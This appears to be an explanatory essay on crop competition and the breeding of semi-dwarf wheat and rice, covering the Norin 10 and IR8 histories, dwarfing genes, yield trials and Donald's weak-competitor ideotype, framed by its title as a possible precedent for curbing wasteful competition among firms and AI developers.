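# Breeding crops to compete less, as a precedent for limiting wasteful competition among firms and AI systems

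## How plants compete, and why their competition lowers a field's yield

In a field of wheat, a plant that grows taller than its neighbours catches sunlight that would otherwise have fallen on their leaves, so it fills more grain and they fill less. The taller plant must also build and maintain a longer stem, which uses resources that could have gone into grain. While its neighbours stay short, it gains more from the extra light than it loses to the longer stem. Once every plant is tall, each gets about as much light as if all had stayed short, but has less left for grain because of its longer stem.

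Plant breeders reversed part of this competition in the twentieth century, including during the Green Revolution, the steep rise in cereal harvests that began in the 1960s. Its short rice varieties lose to taller, leafier types when the two grow together, but yield more grain when they have the field to themselves (Biernaskie, 2022, *Kin selection theory and the design of cooperative crops*). Firms and AI developers also spend heavily on getting ahead of one another, and some of that spending may cancel out, as tall stems do when every plant grows them. The question is whether an outsider, such as a regulator, can remove this kind of waste as breeders removed some of it from cereals.

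### What height brings and what it costs

The value of a tall stem depends on the height of the plants around it. A plant with an 80-centimetre stem gets a great deal of light among 60-centimetre plants but very little among plants a metre tall. *Plant height and evolutionary games* (Falster and Westoby, 2003) therefore treats competition for light as a problem in game theory, the mathematics of situations in which how well a strategy does depends on which other strategies are present.

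In natural stands of *Xanthium canadense*, a fast-growing annual, the dominant plants had less leaf area for their weight than the plants they overtopped. According to a calculation in *The dynamic relationship between plant architecture and competition*, the dominant plants still absorbed more light per gram of plant, because each patch of leaf received much more light. Many plants also grow taller in response to neighbours. Nearby leaves alter the balance of red and far-red light, and a plant that detects the change puts more growth into its stem. *Mixing varieties mitigates early root competition in wheat* describes how such responses can set off an arms race that lowers the output of the whole group.

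Height is the standard example of a competitive trait, one that gains an individual resources mainly by taking them from its neighbours. A plant shows restraint when it competes less than would be best for an individual among unrelated rivals, whether by growing a shorter stem or by leaving a resource unused. The Breakthrough Institute's *Beyond Red Queen Breeding* gives the example of a plant that leaves water in the soil for a dry spell later in the season. A neighbour will usually take that water first, so natural selection tends to eliminate plants that save water in this way.

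Whether a tall plant counts as a good one depends on how yield is measured. Denison (2007), in *When can intelligent design of crops by humans outperform natural selection?*, points out that "seed yield" can mean grams per plant, grams per seed or grams per square metre. Natural selection favours individual plants that leave more seed, and raises yield per area only as a side effect. Farmers now care about yield per area. Sadras (2021), in *Evolutionary and ecological perspectives on the wheat phenotype*, notes that until the end of the eighteenth century they measured yield as seeds harvested for each seed sown, and that small-grain crops in Europe returned between four and seven seeds for each one sown in the 1770s. That measure favoured tall plants with many branches and large root systems.

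Agronomists test how much competition matters by growing the same varieties in pure stands and in mixtures. In a pure stand, all the plants have the same genotype, so a tall plant has equally tall neighbours. In a mixture, different genotypes grow side by side. Agronomists also calculate the harvest index, the share of a plant's above-ground dry weight that is grain. A plant that grows a longer stem without adding grain has a lower harvest index.

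Cossani and Sadras (2021), in *Symmetric response to competition in binary mixtures of cultivars*, grew four Australian wheat varieties in pure stands and in mixtures of alternate rows at two sites in South Australia. The oldest and tallest, Halberd, dates from 1969, and the newest, Scepter, from 2015. In pure stands the newer varieties yielded more, by about 0.6% for each year of release. In the mixtures, Halberd yielded 17% more beside Scepter than in a pure stand, and Scepter yielded 13% less beside Halberd. Since Scepter starts from the higher yield, the amounts of grain gained and lost are closer than the percentages suggest. The plants' water and nitrogen status at flowering did not depend on their neighbours, which suggests that the tall rows were taking light from the shorter ones. The effect almost disappeared where they sowed thinly and added no nitrogen, presumably because small,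 scattered plants shade one another little.

Varieties released almost half a century apart differ in much besides height, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of shorter stems. A greenhouse experiment comes closer. Biernaskie, Garzón-Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the genetic basis of competitiveness and the potential for cooperation*, compared a tall and a dwarf line of thale cress, a small plant common in laboratories, that differ in a single dwarfing gene. When each plant had its own pot, the two lines did not differ significantly in the number of fruits, and the dwarfs had slightly fewer on average. When four plants of the same line shared a pot, the dwarfs produced about 23 more fruits per pot than the tall plants (95% confidence interval 7 to 40), with a similar number of seeds in each fruit. The dwarfing gene therefore raised output only under crowding. Because the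 experiment did not grow tall plants next to dwarfs, it measures how much competition lowers the output of a group of similar plants, but not how much a lone tall plant would have gained among dwarfs.

### Four plants and a formula

Biologists call this pattern a tragedy of the commons. Each individual gains by competing harder, but all end up worse off when everyone does. The name goes back to Garrett Hardin's 1968 account of herders on shared land, summarised in the University of Texas at Austin's *Competitive games among plants*. A herder who adds a sheep gets all the benefit but bears only part of the harm from overgrazing, so every herder adds sheep.

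Biernaskie, following the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank, expresses the conflict in one line. A plant's seed output is proportional to

(x / y) × (1 − y)

Here x is the plant's own competitiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and y is the average competitiveness of its group, including itself. The plant's relative success in competing for resources is x/y, so a plant twice as competitive as the average gets twice an equal share. The group's productivity is 1 − y, which falls as average competitiveness rises because growth that goes into competing is not available for seed.

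If four plants each have a competitiveness of 0.2, each takes an equal share and yields 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, for a total of 3.2. If one plant's competitiveness is instead 0.6, the average rises to 0.3 and the group's productivity falls to 0.7. That plant takes twice an equal share, so it yields 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. The other three yield about 0.47 each, and the total falls to 2.8. The competitive plant gains 0.6 and its neighbours lose 1.0 between them, so the group produces 0.4 less grain.

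Continuing until all four plants have changed gives the following outputs.

| Plants at 0.6 | Group average | Output of each plant at 0.6 | Output of each plant at 0.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | – | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.47 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.40 | – | 1.6 |

Each plant raises its own output when it changes. The second plant goes from 0.47 to 0.90, the third from 0.30 to 0.60 and the last from 0.20 to 0.40. Yet all four end with half their starting output. If just one plant then returned to 0.2, its output would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. The steps represent generations, not decisions by the plants. In each generation, the more competitive type leaves more seed and so becomes more common.

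The model is simple. Biernaskie assumes a dense stand, groups of constant size, and seeds that disperse well enough not to crowd their own relatives. The model also has productivity falling linearly as competitiveness rises, which need not be true of real crops. The figures therefore don't forecast the yield of an actual field, but they show how rising competitiveness can benefit each plant at every step and still halve the group's total output.

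### Why selection goes past the field's best level

On this formula, a group produces most when competitiveness is close to zero, but natural selection does not keep competitiveness that low. A taller mutant in a short field leaves more seed than the plants around it, so its descendants make up a growing share of the next generation even as the field's total declines. *Group Selection has the Potential to Increase Yield and Resource Use Efficiency* (Vain, Semchenko and colleagues, 2026) compares the outcome to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse when both defect than if both had cooperated. The four plants fit the comparison, since each does better at 0.6 than at 0.2 however many of the others have already changed.

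The race does have an end. A plant that competes harder keeps its larger share to itself, while the fall in productivity spreads over the whole group. As the average rises, though, there is less output left to take a share of, and eventually a further step costs the plant more than it brings. For four unrelated plants that point lies at a competitiveness of 0.75. Each plant then yields 0.25, and the group yields 1.0 where it could have come close to 4. With ten unrelated plants the race runs on to 0.9, and the group again yields 1.0, this time out of a possible 10. Larger groups do worse because each plant bears a smaller part of the damage it causes. (The end point lies lower when neighbours are related.)

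How far real plants escalate their competition also depends on how completely they share the resource. The University of Texas at Austin page gives a stepwise example from Farrior (2014) in which all the plants draw on the same light. Taller plants repeatedly invade a shorter community. Once common, they capture no more light than their predecessors did but put more into their stems, until the plants have nothing left for reproduction. In a second version, each plant has part of the light to itself. A taller plant then partly shades its own leaves and gains only half as much from its height, so the escalation stops while the community still produces seed, though only a fraction of what it could.

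The zero in the formula means that a plant spends no growth on competing with its neighbors, though it still has a stem. *The Other Mechanisms by Which the Rht Genes Improve the Harvest Index* cites comparative studies in which excessive shortening reduced wheat yields, and others which indicate that most modern varieties are already in the best range of heights. So the best height for a field's yield is lower than natural selection would produce, but some way above the lowest that breeders could achieve.

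### Taking a larger share and producing more

Many traits that help a plant against its neighbours are not wasteful. Denison contrasts a longer stem with a more efficient photosynthetic enzyme. A plant that grows a longer stem in a crowd intercepts a larger fraction of the available light, but the stand as a whole intercepts no more than before. The enzyme also helps a plant leave more seed, but if every plant has it, the whole field produces more. In the formula, the longer stem acts through x/y and lowers 1 − y. The enzyme would multiply the whole expression, and breeding it out would leave the farmer poorer. One can tell the two kinds of trait apart by asking what happens to the field's total yield once every plant has the trait.

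Denison describes how Boccalandro and colleagues (2003) tried to remove the wasteful response by altering a light receptor in potatoes so that the plants reacted less to crowding. The altered plants produced a greater total weight of tubers, per plant and per square metre, though individual tubers were lighter. The change also affected flowering time and the pores in the leaves, so shorter stems may not explain all of the extra yield.

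Weiner (2019), in *Looking in the Wrong Direction for Higher-Yielding Crop Genotypes*, uses the same distinction to advise breeders. Natural selection has spent millions of years improving traits that serve both the plant and the field, so breeders are unlikely to do better. They have more room to gain where the two conflict, because selection has favoured the plant at the field's expense. Weiner's claim that little remains to improve in basic physiology is about what is likely, and it allows exceptions, such as a new pathway that relied on a substance only fertiliser could supply. The claim about conflicting traits is more certain, because it needs only the kind of arithmetic that the four plants illustrate.

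Actual traits tend to combine the two effects. In the trial by Cossani and Sadras, a pure stand of Halberd, the older wheat, intercepted more light over the season than a pure stand of Scepter. Halberd's build therefore increased the light caught by the whole stand, as well as moving light from one plant to another. Scepter still yielded more because it produced more plant matter from the light it caught. Cossani and Sadras attribute this to the newer wheats' more upright leaves, which let light through to the lower parts of the crop. They find no sign that photosynthesis within individual leaves had improved.

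Neighbouring plants can also raise the total yield by drawing on different resources, for example when one variety roots deeply and another near the surface. *Shift in beneficial interactions during crop evolution* (Fréville, Montazeaud and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies in which mixtures of varieties yielded on average 2% to 5% more than single-variety stands. It is unclear whether this advantage comes from dividing resources, since rice lines that differed only in root depth yielded no more when mixed than when grown separately.

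## Semi-dwarf wheat and rice: what was changed and why yields rose

The wheats and rices of the Green Revolution are semi-dwarfs. One or a few genes make them shorter than older varieties, without the defects of a full dwarf. Their breeders mainly wanted to stop lodging, in which cereal stems fall over, lowering yield and hindering harvest. Tall cereals lodge badly when farmers give them plenty of nitrogen. Shorter stems keep a heavily fertilized crop upright and also leave more of its growth for grain. The four-plant example describes the gain from growing less stem, so the strength of crops as a precedent depends on how much of the rise in yields that gain explains.

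### From Norin 10 to the Mexican wheats

Gonjiro Inazuka, who headed wheat breeding at a station in northern Japan in the early 1930s, bred Norin 10. Its ancestors were a short Japanese wheat, Daruma, and two American wheats, Fultz and Turkey Red. It grew 60 to 110 centimetres tall, while other varieties grew taller than 150 centimetres. In 1946 S. Cecil Salmon, an American agronomist with the occupation forces, acquired seed of Norin 10 and 15 other strains. According to the USDA Agricultural Research Service, some of that seed went to Orville Vogel's breeding team at Pullman, Washington.

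Farmers in Washington State were using more fertiliser every year. They also wanted to sow early in the autumn, which raised yields and reduced erosion, but much of the early-sown wheat on rich soil lodged, or fell over. Vogel (1984), in *Winter Wheat Improvement in Washington to 1982*, recalls that heavy fertilising showed the limits of even Brevor, a short, stiff-strawed wheat that the Pullman programme had released in 1949. The team crossed Brevor with Norin 10. One of the offspring, selection 14, was unfit for sale, but Vogel shared it with many other breeders as a parent. The team released the semi-dwarf Gaines in 1961, and many farmers were soon harvesting more than 100 bushels an acre from it, or about 6.7 tonnes per hectare.

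Norman Borlaug, who bred wheat in Mexico for the Rockefeller Foundation, had met the same obstacle. *Wheat Breeding and its Impact on World Food Supply* (Borlaug, 1968) reports that the best tall varieties yielded at most 4.5 tonnes per hectare on Mexican farms, because they lodged once farmers applied 80 kilograms of nitrogen or more. Borlaug searched the American world collection of wheats for short, strong straw and found nothing usable, so he wrote to Vogel. In 1953 he received a few seeds from the cross of Norin 10 and Brevor. The first attempt to use them failed because rust killed the mother plants before they set viable seed.

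A second attempt in 1955 worked, although many of the offspring had sterile pollen, shrivelled grain or little resistance to rust. Borlaug's team bred out these faults quickly by growing two generations a year, one near sea level in the north and one in the high valleys around Toluca. Farmers received the first two semi-dwarfs, Pitic 62 and Penjamo 62, in 1961, and the best farmers began to harvest between 5 and 8 tonnes per hectare. Related varieties spread to India, Pakistan and Turkey. By the late 1990s more than 70% of the world's wheat cultivars carried one of the original semi-dwarfing genes, according to *The Impact of the Wheat Rht-B1b Semi-Dwarfing Allele on Photosynthesis*.

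### Dee-geo-woo-gen and IR8

The Ford and Rockefeller foundations set up the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines in 1960. Its first breeder, Peter Jennings, made 38 crosses in 1962. The eighth combined Peta, a tall and vigorous Indonesian rice, with Dee-geo-woo-gen, a short variety from Taiwan. *Breeding History* (Hargrove and Coffman, 2006) reports that all 130 first-generation seeds grew into tall plants, and that the second generation, about 10,000 plants, had three tall plants for every short one. Jennings later told Rice Today, IRRI's magazine, that there were no plants of medium height.

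That ratio indicates a single recessive gene, which has an effect only in plants with two copies of it. Every first-generation plant was tall because it had one short copy from Dee-geo-woo-gen and one tall copy from Peta. When such plants fertilise themselves, a quarter of their offspring get two short copies. This made breeding much easier, because a breeder who picked a short plant knew that its descendants would be short too.

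Jennings's colleague Hank Beachell chose 298 plants from the third generation, and one plant among their offspring gave rise to IR8, a rice about 120 centimetres tall. In trials in the dry season of 1966, IR8 averaged 9.4 tonnes per hectare, when the average Philippine farm harvested about one. This comparison overstates the plant's advantage, because the agronomist S. K. De Datta had given IR8 the best management possible. De Datta also made a fairer comparison by growing older varieties at the same levels of nitrogen. IR8's yield rose with added fertiliser, while Peta's fell. IR8's grain was chalky, broke in the mill and hardened after cooking, but IRRI released it in November 1966 because Asia was short of rice.

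### How the genes shorten the stem

Both crops owe their short stems to changes involving gibberellin, a hormone that makes stems lengthen. Wheat cells contain growth-repressing proteins called DELLA proteins. Normally, gibberellin triggers their breakdown, and the stem cells then elongate. In the short wheats, a single-letter change in the DNA places a stop signal near the start of a DELLA gene, *Rht-1*. As *The 160 bp Insertion in the Promoter of Rht-B1i* explains, the plant then makes a truncated protein whose gibberellin-responding region is defective. This protein stays in the cells and keeps repressing growth, however much gibberellin is present.

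Bread wheat has three sets of chromosomes from three ancestral grasses, so it has three versions of *Rht-1*. Norin 10 carries the mutation in two of them, called *Rht-B1b* and *Rht-D1b* (*Rht1* and *Rht2* in older papers). One mutation shortens the plant only moderately because the unmutated versions still respond to the hormone. *Optimizing wheat grain yield* (Flintham, Börner and colleagues, 1997) measured the effects in eastern England and central Germany, using near-isogenic lines, which are almost identical except for the genes under study. Plants with *Rht-B1b* reached about 86% of the height of the tall controls, and plants with *Rht-D1b* about 83%. Plants with both mutations reached 58%. A more severe mutation, *Rht-B1c*, halved the plants' height. None of these mutations dwarfs the ear.

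The rice gene, *sd1*, acts at an earlier step. Its working form supplies an enzyme the plant needs to make gibberellin, and Dee-geo-woo-gen carries a defective form. The plant still responds to gibberellin but produces less of it, so its stem grows less. The trait is recessive because one working copy supplies enough enzyme for a tall plant. When breeders put *sd1* into a Japanese-type rice and grew it in seven environments in Japan, its stems were 27% to 37% shorter. Aquino and Jennings (1966), in *Inheritance and Significance of Dwarfism in an Indica Rice Variety*, found that the dwarfing gene was not linked to sterility or malformed grain, and that minor genes let breeders choose among a range of short heights.

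### What shorter stems add on their own

Comparing whole varieties, such as IR8 and Peta, cannot isolate the effect of height, but comparing near-isogenic lines comes much closer. Flintham and Gale (1998), in *Plant height and yield components of inbred isogenic and F1 hybrid Rht*, put six combinations of dwarfing genes into each of four European wheats and grew them in five trials, with plots laid out so that tall lines did not shade short ones. They fitted curves for total growth, straw and grain against height. The table gives values calculated from those curves, in tonnes per hectare. Straw and grain do not always add up exactly to the total because each curve was fitted separately.

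| Height | Total above ground | Straw and chaff | Grain | Harvest index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 cm | 13.7 | 8.2 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 86 cm | 13.5 | 7.3 | 6.1 | 45% |
| 70 cm | 12.6 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 46% |
| 50 cm | 10.7 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 44% |

Shortening wheat from 110 to 86 centimetres barely reduces its total growth. The crop produces 0.9 tonnes less straw and about 0.6 tonnes more grain, a grain increase of roughly 12%. Below 86 centimetres, total growth falls, and the loss soon outweighs the saving on straw, so 50-centimetre wheat yields less grain than 110-centimetre wheat.

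The best height was between 70 and 100 centimetres in all four varieties, but they needed different genes to reach it. Maris Huntsman, the shortest of the four, yielded most with *Rht-B1b* alone, while April Bearded, the tallest, did best with stronger dwarfing. Richards (1992), in *The effect of dwarfing genes in spring wheat in dry environments. I*, found the same best range over seven dry seasons in south-eastern Australia. The study also found that the major dwarfing genes gave no advantage apart from their effect on height. Short populations outyielded tall ones even when both carried *Rht-B1b*.

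The gain can be larger than 12%. For *The effect of major dwarfing genes on yield potential in spring wheats*, Fischer and Quail (1990) crossed 16 parents and grew random sets of the offspring under irrigation in New South Wales. Plants with both Norin 10 genes generally yielded the most. Plants with one gene yielded 9% to 11% less than these double dwarfs, and tall plants yielded 24% less. The single-gene semi-dwarfs therefore produced about 17% to 20% more grain than the tall plants. Lodging is unlikely to explain the difference, since it was negligible in two of the four experiments and not strongly associated with yield in the other two.

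The average advantage is lower across a wider range of conditions. *Relationships between height and yield in near-isogenic spring wheats* (Chapman, Mathews and colleagues, 2007) compared tall and semi-dwarf versions of six wheats in 81 trials around the world and found that the semi-dwarfs yielded about 10% more. In separate trials in Mexico, the advantage grew with irrigation and was small or absent under the most severe drought. *Global adaptation of spring bread and durum wheat lines*, which covers the same international trials, found that semi-dwarfs did significantly better in 54% of trials where yields exceeded 3 tonnes per hectare, but in only 24% where yields were lower. The semi-dwarf version of one modern wheat, Kauz, did better in just 13% of trials. Its tall version was only 16% taller, so the gene had little excess stem to remove.

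Chapman and colleagues found larger advantages in the older, slightly taller wheats. The varieties that farmers grew before the 1960s were often taller still, so shortening them may have raised yields by more than 10%. Even a 20% gain would be far less than the doubling of yields that made the Green Revolution famous.

### Lodging and the use of nitrogen

Much of the rest came from nitrogen that farmers could not have used on tall plants. Jennings tested this at IRRI in the early 1960s by holding up tall rices, including Peta, with bamboo sticks. Robert Chandler, the institute's director, reported in a history quoted by Hargrove and Coffman that the supported plants yielded about as much as lodging-resistant varieties and responded well to nitrogen, while unsupported plants lost yield when given it. Chandler concluded that lodging was the main reason traditional tropical rices did badly under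 modern management.

The bamboo experiment counts against the idea that the new rices succeeded mainly by wasting less on stems. The propped plants still used resources to grow long stems, yet they yielded nearly as well as the best varieties then available. But those varieties did not include IR8, which did not yet exist. Chandler's account also gives no yields, so "essentially as well" could include a difference as large as the one Flintham and Gale measured in wheat.

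Borlaug's yearly figures for Mexican wheat show the national average yield rising from 750 kilograms per hectare in 1945 to 1,800 in 1962 and 2,790 in 1967. He says the semi-dwarfs did not begin to affect production until 1963. So just over half of the increase came before they had an effect, while Mexican farmers were taking up fertiliser, rust-resistant tall varieties and better irrigation. These improvements continued after 1963, so the semi-dwarfs were not responsible for all of the later increase either.

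Some of Borlaug's fertiliser experiments suggest how fertiliser and dwarfing genes combine to raise yields. On the most exhausted soils of the Bajío, a region of central Mexico, the best variety then available yielded 180 kilograms per hectare without fertiliser and 4,200 with the best fertiliser treatment. Borlaug estimated that dwarf wheats would have yielded 6,500 or more on the fertilised plots. If he was right, they would have added about 55% to a yield that fertiliser had already multiplied by 23. A dwarfing gene could have done very little on the unfertilised plots, because such thin wheat has no heavy ears to make it fall over and hardly any growth to redirect into grain.

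One cannot split the total gain into fixed percentages for genes and fertiliser, because the value of each depends on the other and the calculated shares change with which is added first. A rough division is still possible for the best Mexican farms, where tall wheats yielded at most 4.5 tonnes per hectare. Adding 20%, the upper end of what Fischer and Quail found for a single gene, gives 5.4 tonnes. The rest of the 6, 7 and 8 tonne harvests must have come mostly from the extra nitrogen that upright stems made usable, along with other improvements in the plants and their care.

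Borlaug believed the Norin 10 cross had also brought in separate genes for more fertile flowers in each ear and more stems per plant. Flintham and colleagues later traced higher grain numbers to the dwarfing genes, so some of the effect Borlaug credited to other genes may have come from the short stem.

Pests complicate comparisons over longer periods. In the essay for the Breakthrough Institute, Denison points out that a newer IRRI variety, IR72, outyielded IR8 in side-by-side plantings in 1998, yet yielded less than IR8 had in 1968. Pests had evolved and were taking more of IR8's harvest. Part of every later yield figure therefore reflects breeding and spraying that only preserved earlier gains.

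### Where the saved growth goes

The wheat trials give little support to the idea that shorter plants also raise yield by shading one another less, so that the crop as a whole grows more. In Flintham and Gale's curves, total growth is slightly lower at 86 centimetres than at 110. Richards found that above-ground weight hardly changed with height above a metre and fell by 4.4% for each 10 centimetres below it. In the companion paper, Richards (1992), *The effect of dwarfing genes in spring wheat in dry environments. II*, the taller wheats had larger leaf area. Height genes therefore seem to raise wheat yields by changing how the plant divides its growth, and hardly at all by increasing total growth.

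*Increased Kernel Number in Norin 10-Derived Dwarf Wheat* (1986) examines how dwarfing changes the division of growth between stem and ear. The experimenters grew near-isogenic tall and dwarf wheats in controlled chambers. They cut off every side shoot and gave the tops of all the plants equal light, so a tall plant could gain nothing by overtopping a short one. The dwarfs still had a larger share of their weight in the ear at flowering. The difference in stem length became especially large from 35 days before flowering, but the dwarfs' ears received a larger share of growth only in the last 15 days. The experimenters concluded that this happened because the ears had less competition from the stem, not because they were inherently more vigorous.

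That is competition between two organs of the same plant, not between neighbouring plants. The physiological finding explains where the saved material goes, while rivalry for light explains why wheat had such long stems in the first place. A field of short wheat benefits from reducing both kinds of competition.

The reason yields rose is less certain for rice. The short plants that Jennings selected also had erect leaves, like the newer wheats in Cossani and Sadras's trial, so leaf angle could have added to IR8's yield in a way that wheat's height genes do not. But the propped tall rices, which had traditional leaves, yielded nearly as much as the lodging-resistant varieties, which suggests that leaf angle did not have a large effect in those trials.

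### A later explanation in terms of competition

The breeders' stated aims were mostly about preventing lodging. Vogel wanted stiff, short straw for early sowing on fertilised land. Borlaug listed resistance to lodging among the programme's main aims because it would "permit heavy fertilization". In its 1964 annual report (reprinted in part in Rice Today's *In retrospect IRRI annual report 1964*), IRRI called for varieties that would not lodge and would yield more grain when heavily fertilised. It specified stiff straw, short, upright leaves and a height of preferably no more than a metre.

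Jennings came closest to being an exception. In a 1964 paper he described the build of an ideal rice plant, and Denison credits him with aiming at traits in which the interests of the individual plant and the plant community conflict. Jennings remembered the work more modestly, as an attempt with the physiologist Akira Tanaka to picture the stems and leaves of a higher-yielding plant. The paper contained no data, and Jennings said "it was just philosophy". The Australian agronomist Colin Donald made weak competition an explicit goal of breeding only in 1968, when farmers were already growing Gaines and IR8.

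The explanation in terms of competition is therefore largely a reinterpretation. *Increasing plant group productivity through latent genetic variation for cooperation* (Wuest, Pires and colleagues, 2022) retrospectively describes the dwarfing genes as "cooperative" genes, which made plants put fewer resources into competing and more into grain. It credits these genes, combined with better management and dense, well-fertilised stands, with much of the rough doubling of yield potential in wheat and rice. Denison goes further, writing that moving resources from stems into grain doubled yield.

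Denison's statement goes beyond what the trials support if it refers to the saving on stems alone. Without extra growth, the 110-centimetre wheat in the table would need a harvest index of about 80% to double its grain. The highest that Flintham and Gale recorded was 48%, in very short hybrids. An old variety that put only a quarter of its weight into grain could in principle double its yield without extra growth, but the gain was nearer to 10% or 20% in the near-isogenic trials, where only the height genes differ.

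The broader claim is defensible if lodging also counts as a harm of competition, since the long stems that lodge are a result of the race for light. On this view, the dwarfing genes did remove waste that competition had left behind. But the tall wheats had stood well enough on poor soils, and lodging reached the scale that troubled Vogel and Borlaug because farmers added fertiliser. If yields had risen only because plants put less growth into overtopping one another, the Green Revolution would have been much smaller.

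The breeders also did not need a theory of competition to remove a competitive trait. They could see which plots fell over, weigh what each one produced, and select on those results.

### Costs, and newer dwarfing genes

The Norin 10 genes shorten both the stem and the coleoptile, the sheath that protects a wheat shoot as it grows up through the soil. Vogel calls the semi-dwarfs "notoriously slow emerging" and reports that farmers in the driest parts of Washington preferred Moro, a tall wheat with weak straw, because it came up reliably from deep sowing. Indian researchers met the same problem with the Mexican dwarfs in the 1960s. Seeds that all germinated in laboratory dishes gave poor stands in the field because farmers sowed them at depths that suited tall varieties. In Richards's pot experiments, tall and short lines grew at the same relative rate after emergence, and the tall lines led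 in leaf area and weight mostly because they emerged earlier.

Slow early growth leaves bare ground for weeds, and short plants compete weakly with weeds anyway. But a slow start need not cancel the advantage of a short stem. British researchers tested wheats with these genes under reduced ploughing and found little reason for farmers to stop growing them.

Whether the genes worsen nitrogen use depends on the measure. Agronomists often define nitrogen-use efficiency as grain produced per kilogram of nitrogen available from soil and fertiliser. A gene that raises yield at a fixed rate of fertiliser improves that ratio. However, in some trials the total nitrogen in the harvested grain did not rise even when a dwarfing gene increased yield, and with the severe *Rht-B1c* it fell by more than yield did. When yield rises but grain nitrogen does not, the grain contains less protein per gram, and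 a farmer who wants the old protein content has to supply more nitrogen. Dwarf wheats also tend to have lighter individual grains, and Flintham and colleagues found that this sometimes cancelled the benefit of having more of them.

Breeders are now looking for genes that shorten only the stem. The most promising ones leave the plant responsive to gibberellin, so the coleoptile can reach its normal length. A 2023 paper, *Genetic Effects of GA-Responsive Dwarfing Gene Rht13 on Plant Height, Peduncle Length*, reports that wheats carrying one of these genes, *Rht13*, were shorter, lodged less and yielded more. It also reports that a similar gene, *Rht18*, made plants 24% shorter than their tall counterparts, cut lodging by 51% and raised grain yield by 16%.

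Stronger evidence comes from Australian researchers who compared *Rht18* directly with the older gene, *Rht-B1b*, by putting one or the other into Halberd, the tall wheat in Cossani and Sadras's mixtures. In the field in 2015, the two sets of lines were alike in height, lodging, harvest index and yield, but those with *Rht18* had longer coleoptiles and covered the ground faster. The slow start is therefore a side effect of the Norin 10 genes, and wheat can be short without it. The researchers did not examine nitrogen.

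Other ways of shortening wheat have brought new problems. *Rht4* acts through brassinosteroids, a separate group of growth hormones. *Deletion of TaBSK3‐2B attenuates BR signaling to regulate the Rht4 semi‐dwarf phenotype* (2026) describes tall and short near-isogenic lines. The short plants had more ear-bearing stems, but their ears held fewer and smaller grains and each plant yielded less. A low yield per plant need not mean a low yield per area, but the harvest index did not differ between the tall and short lines, so the growth saved on stems had not gone into grain.

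## The weak competitor as a goal of breeding

Colin Donald's 1968 case for breeding weak competitors started from the way farmers grow cereals. They sow densely, so each plant has neighbours close enough to shade its leaves and draw on the same soil. They also tend to sow one variety per field, so those neighbours have the same genotype. What one plant takes from another adds nothing to the field's yield, so Donald concluded that the variety that yields the most as a crop should be a weak competitor.

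The argument depends on plants being crowded and genetically uniform. Widely spaced plants compete little, so competitive traits do less harm. In a breeder's nursery, where every plant may have a different genotype, a weak competitor loses to its neighbours and looks like a poor plant even if a field of it would make an excellent crop.

Donald wrote of a weak competitor "relative to its mass", so the plant can be healthy and productive while taking little from those around it. Vain and colleagues report that breeders were lukewarm about the idea because they associated weak competitors with weak plants.

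### Donald's model wheat

Most breeders of the time either bred out defects or selected for yield. Donald wanted to add another method, describing the best plant in advance and then breeding towards that description. He called such a model plant an ideotype. *The role of the ideotype in future agricultural production* (2024) describes his wheat ideotype as having a short, strong stem, a few small, erect leaves, a large, erect ear with awns (the bristles on the ears of some wheats), and no side shoots.

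Several of these features limit competition. A short stem and small, upright leaves cast little shade on the next plant, and a plant with a single stem does not spread into its neighbours' space. The large ear, by contrast, is needed because growth saved on stems and leaves adds to yield only if the ear can take it up. Donald therefore wanted many florets, the small flowers that can each form a grain, for every gram of plant.

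Donald did not expect this wheat to succeed under ordinary management. A field of single-stemmed plants needs more seed to produce the same number of ears, and plants that cast little shade suppress weeds poorly. He therefore treated sowing density, plant arrangement, fertiliser and weed control as parts of the design. He thought weak competition mattered most in dense stands on fertile land, where the crop as a whole draws most heavily on its surroundings.

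*Donald's Ideotype and Growth Redundancy* (Zhu and Zhang, 2013) reports that critics argued the model merely described the direction breeders had already taken in the Green Revolution. The success of semi-dwarf varieties is therefore weak evidence for Donald's theory, especially since much of that success came from their resistance to lodging. Two further predictions are a better test because they concern competitiveness in general, not just height.

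### Yield with room to spare and yield in a crowd

Donald predicted that varieties that yield most when widely spaced would tend to yield less when crowded. A plant with spreading shoots and floppy leaves can fill the empty ground around it, but in a dense stand it shades its neighbours.

This matters to breeders because they often have to judge plants before they have enough seed to grow them as a crop. Each new genotype begins as a single seed, and a proper yield plot takes at least 40 grams. *Indirect selection for potential yield in early-generation, spaced plantings of wheat* (Fischer and Rebetzke, 2018) describes a 1976 trial at CIMMYT, the international maize and wheat research centre in Mexico. Researchers grew 36 wheats both as single plants 60 centimetres apart and in ordinary plots. The spaced plants produced between 74 and 196 grams of grain each, and the plots between 5.2 and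 8.2 tonnes per hectare. The correlation between the two yields was 0.33.

The relationship was weak but positive, so Donald's prediction was too strong for these wheats. His practical warning holds up better, because with a correlation of 0.33, the yields of spaced plants accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in plot yield. A breeder who kept the heaviest yielders among the spaced plants would have learned little about which wheat made the best crop. The mismatch came from the traits Donald named, since tall stems and less erect leaves went with higher yield among the spaced plants but not in the plots. The harvest index of one central stem was a much better guide to plot yield, with a correlation of 0.66.

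Other trials have measured how much a variety gains when it gets more room. Sadras describes work on elite CIMMYT wheats in which researchers removed the rows on either side of a central row, or bent them out of the way. The wheats that yielded most as a crop responded least to the extra space. Fischer and Rebetzke cite a similar result for 13 older and newer wheats in South Australia. Edge rows have more room than inner rows, and the varieties whose edge rows gained most had the lowest yields in the middle of the plot.

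These results fit Donald's theory, but part of the relationship may come from how the gain is calculated. If a trial reports the gain at the edge as a proportion of the yield in the middle, a variety with a high yield in the middle will tend to show a smaller proportional gain even if it competes at least as strongly as the others.

### Success in mixtures and yield in pure stands

Donald also predicted that varieties that do well against different genotypes would tend to yield less in pure stands. He could already cite a 1963 study of competition between barley genotypes, in which Wiebe, Petr and Stevens advised breeders to save the poorest plants of a mixed generation.

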